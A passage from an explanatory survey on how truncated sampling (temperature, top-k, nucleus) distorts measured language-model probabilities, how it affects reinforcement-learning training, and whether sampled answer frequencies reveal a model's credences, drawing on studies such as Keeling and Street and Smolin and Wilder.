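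*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on several tasks with ten weighted texts per problem. The weights take almost no extra computation, because the program has already computed each Z to rescale the tokens. The correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at writing database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, but made no significant difference on a task that required the model to state a planning goal formally. To get probabilities of answers instead of texts, Loula and colleagues added up the weights of all outputs with the same meaning.

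They also used the weights while the texts were still incomplete. Their program extends several texts in parallel, drops those whose weights have become small, and copies those with large weights, so a few texts are less likely to dominate the result. Lipkin and colleagues combined a similar procedure with a way to estimate Z when checking every token in the vocabulary would take too long. The program draws tokens until it finds a valid one, then repeats this once. If it rejected r tokens in total, 1/(r + 1) equals Z on average. A faster version never draws the same rejected token twice and uses a different formula. On a task that required data in a fixed format, accuracy rose from 78% with ordinary constraints to 90% with five weighted texts, and the time per problem rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds.

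These results only partly apply to measuring confidence. The weights recover the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, which is all a programmer who wants a valid query needs. Measuring confidence also requires the probability of the deleted texts, since they may contain real answers. Dropping and copying texts can reduce the noise in the estimates, but it can't narrow the gap between the limits.

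### Truncation during training

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in a model's high-scoring answers more likely and those in its low-scoring answers less likely. If the answers are sampled with truncation, they come from Q, but the training calculation normally uses P. The obvious correction is to multiply each token's effect by P/Q, which equals Z for a kept token.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, found that this hardly helps. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on maths problems, sampling with k = 20 and p = 0.95. The mismatch made the model's distribution steadily sharper or flatter, depending on how the training treated answers that ran over the length limit. Multiplying by Z left 98% of this drift in place, because Z is usually close to 1 and the deleted tokens never appear in the samples to be reweighted.

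The usual remedy makes the training calculation match the sampler rather than trying to recover P. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes saving the set of tokens kept at each step while the model writes its answers, then excluding all other tokens during training, so that both calculations cover the same tokens. The paper reports that combining this method with nucleus sampling kept the model's language consistent during training.

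In theory, rescaling over the kept set during training removes the drift, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it removed nearly all of the drift's measured effect. With a larger, 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on new maths problems after ten training steps was 8.8 points higher with the correction than without it. The correction made no difference when they sampled without truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same two options, saving the kept set or switching truncation off, and its experiments switch truncation off.

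The drift also matters when measuring a model's confidence after training, because a truncated sampler used during training can change P itself and make the finished model more or less certain. Full sampling would measure the new P correctly but couldn't show how much of the model's certainty came from the training sampler.

### What a study should record

With the following information, other researchers can reconstruct the sampler and calculate the limits on P:

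| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Temperature, k, p and any other cut, such as min-p | They determine which tokens the sampler deleted |
| Order of temperature and truncation | It can change the kept set |
| Model and software versions, number format and batch size | Defaults change, and rounding can move a token across the cut |
| Z at every step, and the position of the answer | They give the weights |
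| Number of replies, including those without a usable answer | It gives the standard error |

The list includes batch size, the number of texts the program processes at once, because it slightly affects the logits. Khanbayov and Kurban processed one text at a time for this reason.

Software that returns log-probabilities from both before and after truncation needs no special feature to record Z, because at T = 1 the first minus the second is the logarithm of Z. For "Canberra" at p = 0.9, these are −0.33 and −0.23, so the difference is −0.10 and Z is about 0.9. Gareev and colleagues note that one pass through the model is enough to compute both probabilities for a whole text. If both values came from before truncation, every text would get a weight of 1, and the correction would have no effect, with no warning that anything was wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM's default log-probabilities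 cause this problem in training.

If storing every Z takes too much space, researchers can save one number per reply, the sum of the logarithms of Z up to the token that determines the answer. For 500 questions with 100 replies each, that is 50,000 numbers, which fit in less than a megabyte.

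## What does a sampled frequency say about what a model believes?

Suppose a researcher uses full sampling, collects ten thousand replies to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", and finds that 70% of them say yes. That is a good estimate of the probability of an affirmative reply under the model. It doesn't follow that the model has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film, because a credence is an attitude to a proposition and the 70% only describes texts. Keeling and Street argue that current methods may fail to measure credences even if language models have them, and truncation adds to the difficulty.

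The answer depends partly on what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. A person who is 70% sure of rain takes an umbrella partly because of that state. Behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, hold that a credence is a number an observer derives from someone's choices, such as the odds at which she accepts a bet, and that no inner state has to match it. Keeling and Street think researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean the mentalist kind. These researchers want to learn how a model processes a question, and they collect answers and reports of confidence, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices.

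### The argument from the user's settings

Keeling and Street's argument about answer frequencies runs in four steps:

1. If a model has credences, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine them.
2. The frequencies of its answers also depend on the temperature, k and p, which the user chooses.
3. The user can therefore change the frequencies without changing the credences.
4. So frequencies at arbitrary settings don't reliably show what the credences are.

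In the earlier temperature example, the same model answered "yes" in 85%, 95% or 100% of runs, depending on the settings. If each of these frequencies were a credence, the model would have three different credences in the same proposition even though its weights had not changed.

The argument is compatible with there being one right setting. Keeling and Street suggest T = 1, as in training, and p = 1, which is full sampling.

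Keeling and Street still doubt that the resulting frequencies show a model's credences, because they know of no mechanism that would make the answers reliably reflect them. People don't generally answer in proportion to their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and who has to answer yes or no ten times, will probably say yes ten times. Consistency-based estimation assumes that a model with the same confidence would say yes about seven times. Keeling and Street allow that someone may yet justify this assumption, but advise caution until then.

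### From tokens to propositions

Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids the sampler, but a researcher still needs a rule for turning token probabilities into a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street call such rules bridge principles and reject three of them.

The simple principle equates a model's credence with the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". It fails because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" express the same answer, and nothing justifies counting only one of them.

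The additive principle takes a model's credence in a proposition to be the sum of the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens. But a model also gives some probability to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", which neither affirm nor deny the proposition. If the affirmative tokens have a total probability of 0.70 and the negative ones 0.10, the credences in the proposition and its denial add up to 0.80, when they should add up to 1.

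The normalised principle divides the probability of the affirmative tokens by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens, which gives 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. It is based on the idea that only tokens expressing an attitude to the proposition are evidence of a credence. By that standard, "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" are evidence too, yet the principle leaves them out. They are hard to include because a word like "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability of being sampled, say 12%. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into one number.

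The problem is worse when hedges dominate. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.91 to "probably", 0.06 to "Yes" and 0.03 to "No". The normalised principle yields a credence of 0.06/0.09, or about 0.67, based on only 9% of the probability. With a nucleus cut at p = 0.9, "probably" is the only reply left, and the formula divides zero by zero.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defends the same formula, summed over every phrase of assent or dissent, including long ones such as "I couldn't agree more". It deliberately leaves out hedged answers. It argues that "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state. If such comments helped to define the credence, nobody could check whether a model's comments match its credence. This argument works well for "I am quite sure", where we can separate the assent from the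 comment, but less well for a bare "probably", which contains no unqualified assent.

Hofweber and colleagues limit their formula to "revealed belief", meaning belief as shown in a model's answers. If a model could lie, the formula would give the wrong credence. Keeling and Street raise another problem that affects all three principles. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. Choosing one wording is arbitrary, and averaging over many would need its own justification.

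Truncation changes the result each principle gives. In the table, "No" has a probability of 0.10, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.08. Each answer has only one wording, so the simple and additive principles give the same result.

| | Full sampling | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| "probably" | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| "No" | 10% | 11% | 0% |
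| Other tokens | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Credence, simple or additive principle | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Credence, normalised principle | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |

At p = 0.9, the normalised principle has an advantage because renormalisation leaves the ratio of "Yes" to "No" unchanged, so the result stays at 0.875. At p = 0.8, "Yes" and "probably" together reach the threshold, so the sampler deletes "No". The normalised credence then rises to 1, although about 15% of the replies still say only "probably".

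### Can a researcher correct the distortion?

One might object to Keeling and Street that a researcher who knows which sampler was used can correct for its effect, just as someone who knows that a thermometer always reads three degrees too high can still use it.

This is right for temperature. With two one-token answers, raising the observed odds to the power T restores the original odds. When an answer has several wordings, the researcher has to correct each token separately. In the earlier example, where answer B has twelve wordings, answer A has a probability of 40% but appears in 73% of runs at T = 0.6. Correcting the total frequencies of A and B would give 64% for A. Correcting the odds between single tokens and then adding up B's twelve tokens gives the true 40%.

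Top-k and nucleus sampling delete low-probability tokens, and different models can produce identical samples after this deletion. No formula can therefore recover the original probabilities from the samples alone. The correction needs other information, such as the retained mass at every step. The objection therefore weakens Keeling and Street's case about temperature, provided the researcher knows the temperature, but does not affect their case about top-k and nucleus sampling.

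### Is the deleted tail only noise?

Hewitt and colleagues suppose that part of the tail is only smoothing. If so, the small probability of a token such as "triangle" doesn't reflect a belief about Fincher, and deleting the tail might bring the frequencies closer to what the model believes.

The argument is plausible for "triangle" but not for "No" in the table, because a probability of 10% is far too high to come from smoothing. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 still deletes "No".

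Hewitt and colleagues' remedy, eta-sampling, deletes a token only if its probability is below a low floor. They suggest a floor of about 0.09%, which falls when the distribution is flat. A "No" with a probability of 0.1% would survive. A researcher can also use full sampling and ignore replies such as "triangle" when she counts, which removes the noise without removing any answers.

Even perfect desmoothing would recover the distribution of the next word in human text, not the model's belief. If 30% of written answers to a question about Australia's capital name Sydney, the true distribution gives Sydney a probability of 30%. A model could match that figure even if its internal states clearly favoured Canberra.

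### Does reward training change the natural temperature?

Keeling and Street argue for T = 1 because training to predict text repeatedly corrects the model's probabilities at that setting. Developers then train most chat models further by rewarding preferred replies. Hofweber and colleagues point out that this changes the next-token probabilities from those that fit the text to those that earn more reward. Afterward, the probability of "yes" no longer estimates how often "yes" would follow the question in ordinary text.

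Rewards can also push frequencies towards certainty without any change in confidence. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%, and a right answer earns one point. If the model answers A with frequency q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1. Answering A 60% of the time would earn 0.52 points on average, and always answering A would earn 0.60. Real training may not reach this optimum, and developers also reward other qualities, but a reward for correct answers favours a frequency of 100% over one that matches the model's confidence. Liu found that Qwen3-14B's replies agreed with each other far more often after assistant training. This is consistent with the effect of such a reward, although assistant training also makes a model's style more uniform.

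Reward training also normally uses the untruncated probabilities at T = 1, so this is still the setting at which the weights alone determine the distribution. That makes T = 1 the right standard for measuring P, but it doesn't show that P is a credence.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. An imagined scene can be false without being defective, so imagining is not believing. On their view, the internal states of a model trained only on text are correct if they help to predict that text, even where the text is false, so such models generally have no beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, and then they can be beliefs. If this is right, Keeling and Street's reason for choosing T = 1 is weaker for models that may have beliefs than for models that have none.

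In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) instead chose the temperature that made each model's confidence match its accuracy on 1,000 questions, then applied it to another 1,000. This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't find the temperature at which the probabilities equal the model's credences, because credences can be wrong. A person who is 95% sure of her answers but right only 70% of the time still has a credence of 95%.

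### Is the sampler part of the believer?

The last objection rejects the first step of the argument by attributing beliefs to the deployed system rather than to the weights alone. Chatbot users deal with this whole system, which also includes a sampler and the company's instructions. Keeling and Street note that attributing credences literally to language models is easiest under functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between input and behaviour. The sampler also lies between input and behaviour. If the deployed system is the believer, truncation distorts nothing, and a frequency of 100% may reflect what the system believes.

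On this view, an engineer who edits a settings file would change the system's credences in thousands of propositions without giving it any new evidence, and setting the temperature to 0 would make it certain of almost everything it says. That certainty would also be a poor guide to its other behaviour. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the system always answers "yes". If it were certain, it should also accept a bet on "yes" at any odds and report a confidence of 100%. But offering a bet and asking for a confidence are different prompts with their own token probabilities, and the system may well refuse the bet and report 55%. Its credence would have to fit all of this behaviour, so we couldn't infer it from the frequency of one answer alone.

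Besides the weights and the deployed system, a belief could belong to an instance or a persona. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, defined by its weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text it has read and written so far. Other philosophers assign beliefs to a persona that the model adopts. To compare models with instances, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probability judgments after each piece, using 30 cases in each of three subject areas. About half of the variation in the judgments on a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

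When a model reasons before it answers, a sampled frequency pools runs that may assign different probabilities to the same answer. Suppose half of the reasoning texts lead to a 92% probability of "yes" and half to 48%. Under full sampling, "yes" appears in 70% of runs, although no run gives it a probability of 70%. The frequency is an average across runs and need not match the model's degree of belief in any of them. A nucleus cut at p = 0.9 on the answer token raises the 92% to 100% and leaves the 48% unchanged, so the frequency becomes 74%. Cuts during the reasoning could also change the proportions of the two kinds of reasoning, by removing the words that begin one line of argument.

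### Evidence from behaviour

In their main experiment, Smolin and Wilder test whether a single degree of belief can explain what a model does. The experiment covers screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per area, they gave every model 16 prompts at a temperature of 1. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. They inferred a number between 0 and 1 from the answers to one kind of prompt, then used it to predict the answers to the other kind.

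For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Keeling and Street had called a single report of confidence unreliable because it is one random draw from several possible reports. The results suggest that recent models' reports vary too little between draws for this to matter much, at least on these tasks.

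Weaker models were less consistent. Some prompts offered a bet at 2 to 1, some gave a probability threshold of one third, and others set the penalty for a missed case at twice that for a false alarm. Maximising the expected payoff leads to the same decision under all three framings, but weaker models often needed more confidence before they took the bet. The most capable models hardly showed such effects.

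The experiment supports attributing degrees of belief to capable models in the behaviourist sense, or on the related view called interpretationism. On that view, a system has beliefs if an observer can predict its actions well by treating it as a rational believer. But the results count against reading those degrees from answer frequencies. In a simplified form, Smolin and Wilder's formula for a yes/no decision is

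log-odds of "yes" = b · (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

Here z is the degree of belief, t is the threshold for saying yes, and b describes how sharply the model switches from no to yes at the threshold. The frequency of "yes" equals z only if t is 0.5 and b is 1. For t = 0.5 and some illustrative values of b, the frequencies are:

| Degree of belief z | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
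| 0.55 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The decisions of weak models depended only loosely on z, while those of strong models came closer to changing abruptly at a threshold. If a strong model treats "Is it the case that p?" as such a decision, it will answer "yes" almost every time at even a modest degree of belief, without any truncation. A factual question may not work like a decision to screen a patient, so b could be lower there. Truncation makes the change more abrupt. With b = 5, a degree of belief of 0.62 gives a "yes" frequency of 92%, which nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 raises to 100%.

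### Evidence from inside the model

Keeling and Street want evidence of states that cause behaviour, which a pattern in the outputs can't provide by itself. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such evidence in four models. They asked each model 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations they tested, such as the question's topic.

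In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. They subtracted the average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, then scaled the difference and added it while the model processed new questions. This made the model abstain less often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more often. They attributed most of the effect to a change in confidence, and less to a change in the rule for when to abstain. However, they had selected the 50 questions by how far the best option's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the difference may encode a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence.

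Three of the four models always gave their most probable answer, so consistency-based estimation would have assigned 100% confidence to all 1,000 answers. Yet the models' decisions to abstain showed that their confidence varied between questions.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words. These statements separated right from wrong answers less well than the output probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention even after controlling for those probabilities. The researchers concluded from the activations just before the answer that both measures are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models automatically assessed an answer, stored the assessment at the position just after the answer, and retrieved it when a prompt asked for a confidence level. The stored assessment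 explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

If these findings hold more widely, full sampling measures P correctly, but P captures only part of the model's confidence. Truncation removes some of the information that P does contain. Reading the model's activations avoids part of the problem, since for a fixed text they don't depend on the temperature, k or p. But when a model reasons before answering, its activations still depend on these settings, because the settings affect which reasoning text is sampled.

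### What sceptics can still deny

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a wide range of views on whether language models have beliefs. Some sceptics regard the idea as a category error that comes from treating machines like people. Fictionalists accept talk of a model's beliefs as a useful pretence. On either view, full sampling measures how probable a reply is, and truncation can't distort the model's credence because the model has none.

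Sceptics have good reasons to distrust some of the usual evidence that language models have degrees of confidence. Developers train models to imitate human language, so a model's output may include "I'm 75% sure" because people write such things. Success at a task is weak evidence too. Keeling and Street discuss a model that navigates a simulated environment and then describes it. Degrees of confidence about the environment could explain the model's success, but so could statistical patterns in text.

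Activations are also imperfect evidence of belief. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small program trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned something that merely accompanied truth in their training examples. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes that worked well on new data, but warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief. Keeling and Street add that a desire could also leave a trace that correlates with truth, and that a model could represent a statement as true without representing a degree of confidence in it.

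The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. It should be accurate and coherent, the same method should detect it in every subject area, and the model should use it to produce its outputs. The steering experiment bears on the last condition. Its results come from a single model and one type of question, so they are only weak evidence of whether the same method would work for other models or other types of question.

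Sceptics shouldn't argue that language models do nothing but predict the next token because they were built to do that. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Models also go through later training, and the goal that shaped a system isn't a full description of what the system does.

The objection that models' probabilities are incoherent is harder to dismiss. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether models obey basic rules of probability on claims whose truth is uncertain, and found that the models of the time did not. Smolin and Wilder got more favourable results from newer models, but they used a different test. A model can behave predictably without obeying the rules of probability, and people often break those rules too. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could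 agree with all their findings and still deny that the findings show belief.

Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why incoherence is a fault in anything that aims at truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its denial. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case, so the incoherent pair is less accurate.

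Truncated sampling can make a model look less coherent than it is, or more. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.88 when asked whether a statement is true and 0.06 when asked whether it is false, with "no" as the only alternative. These add up to 0.94, close to the 1 that coherence requires. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 leaves the first probability unchanged and reduces the second to 0, so the sum falls to 0.88 and its distance from 1 doubles. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.09, they add up to 1.04, but the same sampler turns them into 1 and 0, which add up to exactly 1 and make the model look perfectly coherent.
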